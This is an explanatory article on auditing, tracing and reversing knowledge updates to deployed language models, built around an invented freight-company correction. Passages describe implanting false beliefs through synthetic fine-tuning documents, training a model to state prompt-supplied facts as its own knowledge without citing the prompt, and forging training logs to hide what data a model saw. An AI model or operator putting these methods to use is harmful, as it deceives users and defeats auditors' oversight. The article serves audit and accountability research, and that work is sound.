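# Auditing, tracing and undoing changes to what a deployed language model knows

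## Four ways to change what a deployed model knows

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, which determines most of what it can state about the world. That text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Companies reorganise and officials change jobs after that date, so the model's answers gradually become outdated. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) calls this process continuous knowledge drift. Anyone who runs a model for the public therefore has to correct it from time to time, and some of the corrections will be wrong.

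An operator can make such a correction in four main ways. The operator can add a document to a collection the model searches, add an entry to a memory attached to the model, alter a few of the model's internal numbers by calculation, or train the model further. All four methods can produce the same new answer to the same question, but they differ greatly in what they leave for a reviewer to inspect and in how easily the operator can undo the correction.

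Here, saying that a model "knows" something means only that the model answers and acts as if it were true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses "believes" in the same limited sense.

### The model and what surrounds it

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Current systems have billions of weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, which an operator can load, archive or compare with another checkpoint. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing checkpoint.

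The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers: the user's question, the earlier conversation and anything the operator adds. For example, according to Anthropic's *System prompts* documentation, the Claude apps put a standing text at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current information. One published version lists Claude Fable 5.1 as Anthropic's most advanced generally available model, a fact that will go out of date. Another edition of the page shows dated versions of the text with the changes in bold, so anyone can see what changed and when.

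A deployment is a model in use plus everything attached to it, such as the system prompt, search tools and any added memory. Two deployments can therefore run the same checkpoint and still give different answers about the same fact. For example, updates to the Claude apps' system prompt do not reach customers who use Claude through Anthropic's API.

### A correction that turns out to be wrong

Helen Marsh was chief executive of Velmora Freight, an invented shipping company, when the model's training text ended. She leaves in March. A trade newspaper reports that the board has appointed Daniel Osei, and the operator of an assistant for investors corrects the assistant to match. Over the next three weeks, the operator makes forty more corrections about other companies. Velmora then announces in its official filing that the new chief executive is Ruth Calder and that Osei was only a candidate.

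The operator now has to withdraw the Osei correction, keep the other forty and enter Calder's name. How much work that takes depends on where the Osei correction was stored.

### A document in a retrieval store

The simplest method is for the operator to save the newspaper report itself in a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents. Software then adds the report to the index that the search runs on. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) described the design that gave the method its usual name. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a separate network to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that a question's vector lies close to those of relevant passages. When a question arrives, the system finds the passages with the nearest vectors and adds them to the question,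 and the model answers from the combined text.

The Osei report is stored outside the model in ordinary language, where anyone with access to the store can read it. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it affects an answer only if the search returns it for that question.

Lewis and colleagues tested how much the model's answers depend on the store. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built one index from each year's Wikipedia, and asked the same model who held each office. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. Swapping the index replaced most of the answers without any training. With the 2018 index, the model still gave the 2016 leader in 12% of cases. Those names could have come from the weights or from newer passages that mention a predecessor.

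### An entry in an edit memory

An edit memory is a component outside the model's original weights that stores individual corrections and applies one when a query matches it. Its entries are readable in some designs but not in others.

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, a system that stores its entries as text. One example pairs the question "Who is the UK PM?" with the answer "Boris Johnson", and the Velmora entry would look much the same with Osei's name in it. A small classifier predicts whether any entry applies to an incoming query. If one does, a second small model writes the answer using that entry, without involving the main model. If none does, the main model answers as usual. An investor who asks about Velmora and then about the weather may therefore get answers from two different models without any sign of the switch.

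GRACE, from Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, stores each correction as a pair of vectors (lists of numbers) instead. It attaches to one layer, or stage, of the model's calculation. When the model gets a query wrong, GRACE saves the vector computed for that query at that layer as a key. It then trains a second vector, in 100 small steps, until inserting it at the same layer makes the model give the right answer. A radius sets how close a later query's vector must be to the key for GRACE to insert the second vector.

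An engineer can list and count these entries, but can't tell from an entry's key, trained vector or radius that it concerns Velmora Freight. The operator needs a separate record of which entry holds which correction. Several corrections may share one entry, because GRACE widens an existing entry when a nearby query calls for the same answer. In a question-answering test by Hartvigsen and colleagues, 1,000 corrections ended up in 137 entries.

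Both designs leave the original weights unchanged. *MedKIT* (2026), a comparison of twelve updating methods on medical knowledge, concludes that such methods, like retrieval, therefore cannot directly alter unrelated knowledge. They can still affect unrelated answers indirectly. If a question about another freight company triggers the Osei entry, the answer to that question changes too, even though the original weights stay the same.

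### A weight edit

A weight edit is a small, calculated change to selected weights, meant to alter one fact or a batch of facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and demonstrated it by making a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. They had found evidence that certain middle layers play a large part in recalling facts about a named subject. ROME treats one matrix (a rectangular table of weights) in such a layer as a kind of lookup table. It computes the vector that stands for the subject, here "Velmora Freight", and searches for an output vector that would lead the model to say "Daniel Osei". It then adjusts the matrix so that the first vector produces the second, while changing the matrix's other outputs as little as possible.

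The operator has replaced one set of numbers with another, leaving the file's size and format unchanged. The file does not contain Osei's name as text, nor the date, the newspaper or the person who made the edit. Anyone who holds the checkpoint can read the numbers, but recovering the fact from them is harder. He, Song and Sun (2025) point out in *Knowledge Updating?* that researchers still dispute whether a fact has a location in the weights. On the rival view, each fact is spread over many weights and each weight serves many facts, so any edit affects other knowledge.

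The edit takes effect as soon as the operator loads the new weights. From then on, every query passes through the altered matrix, including queries that have nothing to do with shipping. The practical advantage is that the model has nothing to look up. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that direct weight edits added no delay to answers but took longer to make than saving a piece of text. Methods that keep knowledge outside the model were generally quick to update but slower to answer.

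Ren and colleagues also examined edits to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. An edited model could produce the right next word and then return to the outdated fact in its reasoning. An assistant with the Velmora edit might begin with Osei and then go back to Marsh as it reasons.

### Retraining on new text

Retraining covers any further gradient training, which makes many small adjustments to the weights, each making the desired text a little more probable. The most extreme form is training a new model from scratch. Hartvigsen and colleagues put that at 21 days on 2,048 processors and more than $2.4 million for an early LLaMA model, which is far too much to spend on updating one fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Fine-tuning costs far less. Work by He and colleagues distinguishes full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, from parameter-efficient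 fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of them. LoRA, a common parameter-efficient method, trains small extra matrices that the operator can keep in a separate file or add into the weights.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show what it takes to train one fact thoroughly into a model. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, and a language model turned this description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They put a marker in front of each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts, because otherwise the trained model brought up the fact in answer to unrelated questions. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on the mixture.

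The trained model used the new fact in practical tasks and mostly held to it when a second model argued against it over several turns. A model that had the fact only in its prompt often abandoned it, and a weight edit hardly produced a coherent belief at all. Facts that contradict basic science stayed fragile even after training. Osei's appointment as an executive at a mid-sized freight company is plausible, so a trained model would probably believe it firmly, which becomes a problem once the filing arrives.

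After retraining, a reviewer can read the training documents if somebody kept them. The retrained checkpoint is as hard to read as an edited one, and its changes can extend through the whole model. As with a weight edit, these changes affect every answer once the operator deploys the new weights.

### The same facts by different routes

Liu and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same set of real events from January 2024 to October 2025, all after the knowledge cutoff of their model, Llama 3.1 8B. Besides ROME, they tested MEMIT, a successor that edits many facts at once, and WISE, which stores its corrections in extra weights alongside the original ones. They also asked about events before 2024, for which the updates should not have changed the model's answers. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

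| Method | Single events, 2024–25 | Events before 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 11.3 | 46.0 |
| Weight edits (ROME) | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| Weight edits (MEMIT) | 8.0 | 25.2 |
| Extra weights (WISE) | 11.1 | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 71.2 | 35.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 80.3 | 10.8 |

ROME edits one fact at a time, so a long run of changing facts is a hard test for it, and its poor score on new events is weak evidence of how well a single careful edit would work. ROME and plain retrieval both fell to 10.8% on the older questions, shown in the second column. ROME's score fell because it had damaged the weights. Retrieval left the weights unchanged, but it searched a store that held only facts from 2024 onward, and the model relied on what it found there.

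Another experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. Their own retrieval system, running on GPT-4o, searches and also asks the model to recall earlier events. It scored 64% on the older questions with the recall step and 6% without it. An operator can restore the original 46% at once by switching plain retrieval off, but has to repair or replace the weights of a ROME-edited model, and the two scores alone don't show which of these is needed.

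### Three questions that come apart

A reviewer of the Velmora correction needs to find out what the operator changed and what followed from it, where the assistant's answer came from when it names Osei, and whether the operator can undo the change. These are separate questions, because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in a marked part of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model. When the unmodified model followed such a fact, its answer almost always cited the prompt as the source. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of other facts, each document preceded by its own fact in the prompt. On simple questions about facts the model had never trained on, the share of answers that followed the prompt without mentioning it rose from 9% to 86%. In such a deployment, the change is one readable line of text that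 the operator can easily delete, yet the answer presents the fact as the model's own knowledge.

Weight edits can have the opposite problem, where an operator can undo a change without knowing everything it affected. An operator who saved the checkpoint from before the Osei edit can reload it and restore the old weights exactly without learning which other answers the edit disturbed. After a retraining run, a complete archive of the 40,000 documents shows exactly what the model was trained on, but not how to remove their effects. Reloading the earlier checkpoint would remove the Osei correction, along with any of the other forty corrections the operator had trained in since.

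Real deployments also combine these routes. Lewis and colleagues watched their system write a quiz question about Hemingway from retrieved passages. One passage strongly influenced the model as it began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but that influence faded after the first word. The same generator could complete the title without retrieval, so the passage had prompted the start of the title and the model had completed it from its weights. When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question in one factual set, the full system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time.

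Some designs do not fit neatly into one of these four ways. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) keeps the search step of a retrieval store but changes what the search returns and how the model uses it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, note that researchers do not agree whether a retrieved document counts as external memory or as part of the model's working context. It is more useful to describe each kind of memory, as they do, by where it is stored, how long it lasts, how it is written and read, and how far it can be controlled.

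In the Velmora example, suppose the operator added the Osei report to the store in March and fine-tuned the model on the store's contents a week later. When the filing arrives, deleting the report removes the only readable copy, but Osei's name is still in the weights. The assistant may keep giving that name if a search finds no passage about Velmora.

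## What an audit can rest on: the record of a change or the changed model

A change to a deployed model is auditable if someone other than the person who made it can establish what was changed and what followed, using evidence that the person could not simply have made up later. That evidence can come from the change record, which lists who made the update, when, why, from what source, and which versions came before and after. A reviewer can also examine the system itself by reading the retrieval store, comparing saved weights, or questioning the model.

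In the Velmora case, a reviewer who opens the store finds the newspaper report, and a reviewer who questions the assistant is told that Daniel Osei is chief executive. Neither learns who added the report or whether anyone looked for a company filing first. After a weight edit or retraining, a reviewer learns even less, because they have only numbers and the model's behaviour to examine. Better tools for reading weights might narrow that gap, but there is a mathematical argument that nobody can determine from the weights which documents a model trained on, however good the tools are.

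### Why the weights cannot prove what went into them

The argument comes from *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021). Unlearning means removing a training example's influence from a model, typically because someone has withdrawn permission to use their data. The model's owner then has to convince an outsider that that influence is gone.

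Their first premise is about how training works. At each step the trainer takes a batch of examples, computes for each one the adjustment that would reduce the model's error on it, and applies the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t, x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights before the step, $b$ for the number of examples in the batch, $\nabla L(w_t, x_i)$ for the gradient (the direction in which the error on example $x_i$ grows fastest), and $\eta$ for the step size.

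A batch affects the weights only through the average of its documents' gradients, and different batches can have the same average. In a toy model with a single weight, four documents might have gradients of 3, 5, 2 and 6. The first two average 4, and so do the last two. Anyone who sees only the weight before and after the step cannot tell which pair the trainer used.

Two batches rarely give exactly the same update to billions of weights, but larger batches are more likely to give nearly the same one. If the examples are drawn independently from one source, and $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the update from a single example, the chance that the update from a batch of $b$ examples differs from the long-run average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$. Two separate batches therefore give updates within $2\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $(1-\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2))^2$.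 For $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this probability is at least 81% with 1,000 examples per batch and at least 98% with 10,000.

Suppose an owner trained on the Osei report and kept a checkpoint after every step. For each batch that contained the report, the owner finds a batch without it that produces almost the same step, and records that one in the training log instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The checkpoints are unchanged, but they now have two plausible histories, one with the report and one without. The final weights are compatible with both, so they cannot prove either.

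The owner can also forge the log. In a scheme called proof of learning, the owner hands over checkpoints and batches so that a verifier can recompute the training steps. The scheme was designed to guard against a thief who holds only the finished model and would struggle to invent a whole training history. An owner with something to hide already has the real history and needs to alter only a few steps. Forbidding changes to the log doesn't solve this, since the owner can write a new one. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim to unlearning an auditor can check is that the owner followed a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny. They suggest verifiable computation, in which the machine produces a proof of what it computed and on which data. Even that would need controls on where the data came from, because an owner could run a genuine computation on a forged batch.

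Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They replaced batches containing one chosen example and came within about $10^{-6}$ of the true step when batches held 1,000 examples. The strongest reply is *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024). To test whether a forgery's error could be mistaken for ordinary hardware noise, they recomputed honest training steps and measured the noise. For the digit-reading network, it was around $10^{-8}$ on the same graphics processor, and zero with deterministic settings switched on.

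When forgeries replaced a whole batch, their error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times at the least precise. When they replaced one example in a large batch, the error was sometimes close to the noise, mainly if the model already fitted that example well. But an example comes up many times during training, and the owner has to forge the replacement successfully each time.

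A verifier who knows which hardware was used can therefore catch the known forgeries, but one who doesn't may reject honest logs. In the same experiments, steps computed on one type of processor and recomputed on another differed by up to $10^{-6}$ even under deterministic settings, far above a threshold of $10^{-8}$ set from a single machine. The largest model tested had 5.7 million weights, far fewer than deployed language models have. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a later analysis, finds that a randomly drawn example almost never works as a forgery, but it treats deliberately engineered examples, which may work, as a serious threat. *zkUnlearner* (2025) responds to the call for verifiable computation with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. It also adds defences against the two published forging methods.

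The attack is still mathematically possible, but it is weaker in practice than it first appeared. An operator who wants to be believed should write the record as the work happens and place some of the evidence outside its own control.

The argument is also limited to where the weights came from, so a reviewer can still test what the model does now. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) replaces the standard of "as if retrained without the data", which it describes as generally impossible to audit, with a statistical test of whether the model's outputs are independent of the removed information. Such a test could support a claim that the assistant no longer favours Osei, but it could not identify the document that made it do so.

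### What the record has to contain

Zhang and colleagues, whose survey of model memory also covers governance, propose a certificate for each update or deletion. It has seven parts:

- the fact concerned, with its sources and saved copies of the evidence
- the dates between which the fact holds
- the method of updating
- the test results
- further checks on long texts, conflicting facts and unfamiliar phrasings
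- the rollback point, with an analysis of what a rollback would affect
- the version identifiers, operation logs and chain of approval

They offer sample thresholds, such as success on about 90% of test questions and no change to about 95% of neighbouring facts, but say that each deployment should set its own. The list has no separate place for the reason behind a change, which a reviewer needs most when the source turns out to be wrong. It also omits hashes, though elsewhere they recommend fingerprints and separate version histories for weights, indexes and memory logs.

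Author, time, reason, source and tests belong in the record on every route. The rest depends on where the change went.

| Route | What went in | Details needed to identify or repeat it | Restore point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | The document and its hash | How the software split and indexed it | Snapshot of the store and its index |
| Edit memory | The correction in words | The entry that holds it, the matching rule, and any other corrections in that entry | Copy of the memory from before the change |
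| Weight edit | The correction in words | Method, settings and layer | Earlier checkpoint, or the original values of the altered weights |
| Retraining | Every training document, in order | Starting checkpoint, step size, random seeds, software and hardware | Earlier checkpoint |

For the two weight-based routes, "the correction in words" or the training documents may be the only readable trace of the change.

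Suppose the operator put the Osei report in the retrieval store. The record might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry for the update |
|---|---|
| Record | U-0001 |
| Author and approver | J. Lind; P. Amadi |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 09:14 UTC |
| Reason | Helen Marsh has left; assistant still names her |
| Source | Trade newspaper report, 11 March; saved copy D-8841, hash 7be1… |
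| Intended scope | Questions about who leads Velmora Freight |
| Store before and after | Snapshot 311, hash a40c…; snapshot 312, hash 19d7… |
| Model weights | Unchanged, hash c55e… |
| Tests | 20 questions on Velmora, 19 answered as intended; 200 on other companies, no answers changed; all outputs saved |
| Restore point | Snapshot 311 |

An answer needs its own log, because the store, the prompt and the model can all change between one question and the next.

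| Field | Entry for one answer |
|---|---|
| Answer | A-557120, 20 March 2026, 14:02 UTC |
| Question | "Who runs Velmora Freight?" |
| Model version | Checkpoint hash c55e… |
| System prompt | Version 14, hash 88b0… |
| Store version | Snapshot 326, hash 5f19… |
| Passages in the prompt | D-8841, passage 1, hash e2c4…; D-2207, passage 4, hash 03fa… (an old profile of Marsh) |
| Edit-memory entry fired | None |
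| Decoding settings | Temperature 0; limit of 200 tokens |
| Serving system | Software version and processor type |
| Output | "Daniel Osei is the chief executive of Velmora Freight." |

When the filing names Ruth Calder, the operator can search the answer logs for D-8841 and find every answer that had the report in its prompt. The report's presence doesn't establish that it caused the answer, but the search gives the operator a list of investors to contact. The "none" beside the edit memory also rules out that memory as a source of the error. If the operator had made a weight edit instead, the log could only narrow the search to everything the model wrote after the edit went live, because a weight edit takes part in every answer.

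The wrong correction should stay in the history after it is withdrawn. *Monitoring Auditable Claims in the Cloud* (2023) describes a database of claims in which nobody can alter a stored revision, but its owner can file a new one that supersedes it. In the Velmora log, with forty other corrections already filed, U-0042 would withdraw U-0001 and U-0043 would enter Calder's name.

Software can make people keep such records. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing small, interpretable models. It saves every edit with a time, an identifier and an automatic description that the user can expand. Users can't save the model until they have examined and confirmed all the edits. The automatic description can cover what changed, but only the user can supply the reason.

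### Hashes, signatures and dated versions

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash if the hash function is a sound modern one. If the hash of the checkpoint on the operator's disk matches the hash in the March record, the checkpoint is bit for bit the same file that someone hashed in March.

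A matching hash doesn't establish that a file's contents are true, since even the Osei report has a valid hash. It also doesn't establish how the file was made, or that the server answering investors has loaded it. An operator who controls the log as well as the file can replace both. Lodging the hash with an outside party on the day of the update prevents the operator from making an unnoticed replacement later, but it doesn't reveal whether the training log was already false.

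In model signing, the publisher signs the hash of the model file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. A signature on the Velmora checkpoint would show that it came from the operator, or from someone who had stolen the operator's key, but not whether the edits inside it were sensible.

Customers who use a model over the internet usually can't hash its weights, because the provider keeps them. They get a version name instead. A dated name is supposed to keep referring to one fixed model, while a general name moves to each new release. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) warns that cloud models may change without notice even when the provider versions them. It covers industrial plants where a language model proposes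 how to recover from a fault and a separate program checks the proposal. It advises operators to log the model's identifier with every decision and to replay a set of recorded faults at each update. It also advises them to store each proposal with the context the model retrieved, the checker's verdict and the outcome, and calls this record "non-negotiable for industrial use".

Hashes also create some work. In Git, the version-tracking system most programmers use, each saved state's identifier is a hash computed partly from the identifier before it, so removing an old file changes every later identifier. The project log in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) records a case in which the project removed an archive of source files from its history and signed a table matching 54 old identifiers to new ones. The table omitted five later states, including three from the amendment that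 had authorised the removal, so the project had to issue an addendum. It also deleted a label marking the last state that contained the archive, because moving the label to a version without the archive would have made it false. The original survives in a sealed, unpublished backup.

### Why a replayed question may get a different answer

A reviewer who has the answer log might give the same model the same question and passages and expect an identical answer. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so its answer should not vary by chance.

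*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The company's researchers asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the wording diverged further after that.

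This happens because computers store these numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes many users' questions together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size, so the number of other people using the server affects the last digits of the calculation. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide between them, and everything after that word may change.

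The company's researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the researchers had not fully optimised the code. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models. A different processor or software version can still change the result, which is why the sample log has a line for the serving system.

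For the Velmora operator, a replay that produces different wording is weak evidence that someone tampered with the log. A replay that gives Marsh instead of Osei deserves more attention, because small differences have little room to build up in a short factual answer. Even then, the model may have given the two names nearly equal probability, since its prompt contained both the newspaper report and the old profile. Repeating the question many times and counting the names would give the reviewer better evidence than one replay. Only the saved output is dependable evidence of what the investor read.

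### An audit that old records made possible

*Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes how two researchers found that results they had published in-house were wrong, and could work out by how much. They were building a program that collects information from websites, with a language model answering a fixed list of 20 questions about each company. They kept their findings in a shared wiki where, by convention, pages are added and amended but not deleted. Each log entry names the person responsible and the AI tool they used.

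Two early experiments, each on a different manufacturer, had reported answers to all 20 questions. Later, one of the researchers checked a new version and noticed an answer that gave its source as "Prior knowledge". The model couldn't read the answer on the page, so it had used what it learned in training. This made the researcher doubt the earlier scores and go back to the saved results. The scoring program had counted any response as an answer, including admissions that the information was "not visible on this page".

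The project had kept the response to every question, so the researcher could recount the scores without rerunning either experiment. They fell to 14 and 12. After correcting the scoring and rerunning both experiments, the researcher got 18 for each. This all took three days, and the wiki still has the original claims beside the corrections.

This is a single case from a private project with two researchers, reported by the people who designed the wiki template, and they didn't compare it with a simpler way of keeping notes. Still, it is clear why the recount needed the raw answers. Two saved scores of 20 would have been useless, even hashed and signed, because the mistake was in the scores. A Velmora record of "19 of 20 correct" has the same weakness unless the operator also keeps the 20 questions and the assistant's replies.

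### What logging costs

Storage needs vary greatly by route. A copy of a newspaper article takes almost no space. A checkpoint with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes 140 gigabytes, so saving a full copy after each of 41 weight edits would take about 5.7 terabytes. Answer logs grow with use, although the operator can store each passage once and refer to it by its hash.

Privacy is harder to deal with. The update record contains the names of two employees. The answer log contains investors' questions, and a run of questions about Velmora from one fund might reveal that the fund plans to buy the company. Limiting access and storing users' identities separately from their questions both help, but an auditor can't replay a question that the log leaves out.

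The operator also has to choose how long to keep everything. If the assistant's logs expire after 14 days, the first week of affected answers will have been deleted by the time Velmora's filing appears, three weeks after the Osei correction. Keeping logs for a year avoids that, but a break-in could then expose a year of questions. If the law sets a minimum period, the operator still has to decide whether to keep records longer.

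Deletion requests conflict with the need for a tamper-evident log. Zhang and colleagues point out that a deletion has to reach caches and logs as well as the data and the index, but a log that nobody can alter is valuable because nothing disappears from it. One compromise is to keep personal text in a separate file and put only its hash in the permanent log. The operator can then delete the text and keep the hash as evidence that something was there. If the text is a short, guessable question, the operator should add random characters before hashing and delete them along with the text. Otherwise, an outsider could test guesses against the hash.

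*CDEdit* (2022) instead describes a way to edit blockchains, which are shared ledgers built to resist alteration. It uses a chameleon hash, which lets the holder of a secret key replace content without changing the hash. Only people with the right permissions can make a replacement, and an audit procedure recovers the privilege level of whoever made it and an accountability record. A company could use such a ledger to erase an investor's name without breaking the rest of its log. Reviewers would then have to trust both the hashes and whoever controls the keys.

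## What it means to undo a change

The Velmora operator can use a good change record to find which correction to withdraw, but still has to decide what the system should be like afterwards. The operator might want the exact files from the morning of 12 March, just an assistant that no longer names Daniel Osei, or the assistant that would exist today if nobody had entered his name but the other forty corrections had still been made. People call all three "undoing" the change, but a method can achieve one without achieving the others.

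### Three goals

Let $S_0$ be the state of the whole system before any corrections, including its weights, retrieval store, edit memory and system prompt. Each update $u_k$ turns $S_{k-1}$ into $S_k$. Suppose update $k$ was wrong, and the operator has made $n$ updates by the time anyone notices.

Exact restoration recovers every stored bit of $S_{k-1}$, which a reviewer can confirm by comparing hashes. If training is going to continue, restoring the weights alone is not enough. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) also includes the state of the optimiser, the software that turns gradients into weight changes. Common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, so two models with identical weights but different averages will give the same answers until training resumes, then diverge.

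Behavioural reversal makes the system answer as $S_{k-1}$ did, whether or not its weights are restored. For example, a toy model answers a question with the sum of its two weights, which start at 3 and 1, so the answer is 4. An edit raises the first weight to 5, and the answer becomes 6. A second edit lowers the other weight to −1, and the answer returns to 4, although neither weight has its old value. A question that depends on the first weight alone would still get a changed answer.

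Counterfactual removal produces the state that would exist if update $k$ had never happened and all the later ones had:

$$S_n^{-k} = u_n(\cdots u_{k+2}(u_{k+1}(S_{k-1})))$$

For Velmora, this is a system with the forty other corrections but without the Osei correction. Because the Osei correction came first, no such system has ever run, so nobody has tested it and the operator has no saved hash to compare it with.

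A successful undo restores Helen Marsh's name, but she has also left, so entering Ruth Calder's name is a separate update. The operator could instead write Calder's name directly over Osei's. That would correct the answer, but any side effects of a weight edit for Osei might remain.

### What "without the update" refers to

For a retrieval store, the counterfactual state is usually easy to describe: the same documents minus one. For a trained model it is not even a single state, because training involves random choices and two runs on the same documents end with slightly different weights. The usual formal definition therefore compares probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set it out as follows. Let $A(D \setminus F)$ be a model trained on all the documents $D$ except the unwanted ones $F$, and let $U$ be the model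 that the removal method produces. For every set $R$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the removal method is exactly as likely as retraining to produce any given result. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one than under the other.

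A claim of an exact match means little until the operator specifies the training procedure $A$. When a document is removed from a batch, the trainer can leave its place empty or move the remaining documents up to fill the gap. Abdullah X tried both on the same retained documents and got different weights, neither of which is wrong.

The model may also lack the information needed to find the counterfactual state. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) illustrates this with a learner that takes labelled points on a line and keeps only the leftmost positive one. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the model "3". If the point at 3 must be removed, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. A removal method given only the model and the unwanted point gets the same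 input in both cases, so it cannot be right for both. The operator can avoid this problem by keeping the other points, which is a further reason to keep records.

### A formal definition of behavioural reversibility

Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, define the behavioural goal for weight edits. An edit $E$ turns the original weights $\theta_0$ into $\theta_1 = E(\theta_0)$, and a rollback $R$ turns those into $\theta_2 = R(\theta_1)$. The model is reversible if

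$$d(M_{\theta_2}) \approx d(M_{\theta_0}) \quad \text{for all } d \in D$$

where $M_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $D$ is a list of dimensions of behaviour. They use four.

| Dimension | How Caddeo and colleagues measure it |
|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Whether the model finds the intended answer likelier than its rival on the main prompt |
| Generalisation to paraphrases | The same comparison on reworded prompts |
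| Locality | Whether the model still prefers the correct answer about related subjects that nobody edited |
| Global stability | How well the model predicts 1,000 ordinary English sentences |

Caddeo and colleagues treat reversibility as a matter of degree, and the definition does not require a rollback to restore the old weights. It covers only one edit followed by one rollback. Their own rollbacks nearly always restored the old fact without fully restoring the rest of the model's behaviour.

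The "≈" sign is the weak point because it has no fixed threshold. Each $d$ is also a score over many prompts, so two scores can match even when the answers differ. A model might get 80 of 100 neighbouring questions right before the edit and 80 right after the rollback, yet have changed its answer on 40 of them, with 20 newly right and 20 newly wrong. To rule that out, a reviewer has to compare the answers one by one.

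### How many questions would establish it

A typical test case in Caddeo and colleagues' dataset has one main prompt, two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. They ran 1,000 such cases with ROME, which is good evidence of how the method performs on average. An operator who has reversed a single correction has only that correction's 13 prompts to check. Even if all 13 answers match those from before the correction, the model could still be answering about a fifth of such questions differently.

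If a share $p$ of answers has changed, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen questions all miss the changes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$ unless $n$ is small. So if 300 questions show no difference, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers have changed. With 3,000 questions, the bound falls to 0.1%. The operator needs a separate sample for each kind of question, since testing 300 paraphrases doesn't test answers about neighbouring companies. If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a day, a 0.1% change rate still means 100 changed answers daily.

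Even a fairly large sample can miss rare effects. Feng and Stiller (2026) studied a different problem with the same difficulty, secrets planted in language models, in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They ran all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set and found 30 cases in which at least one prompt drew out the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in an expected 41% of those cases. Finding no leaks in 256 prompts supports a leak rate below about 1.2%, which could still mean about 48 leaking prompts in the full set. Proving a complete reversal therefore requires covering every question in the set or finding a mathematical shortcut, because one changed answer is enough to disprove it.

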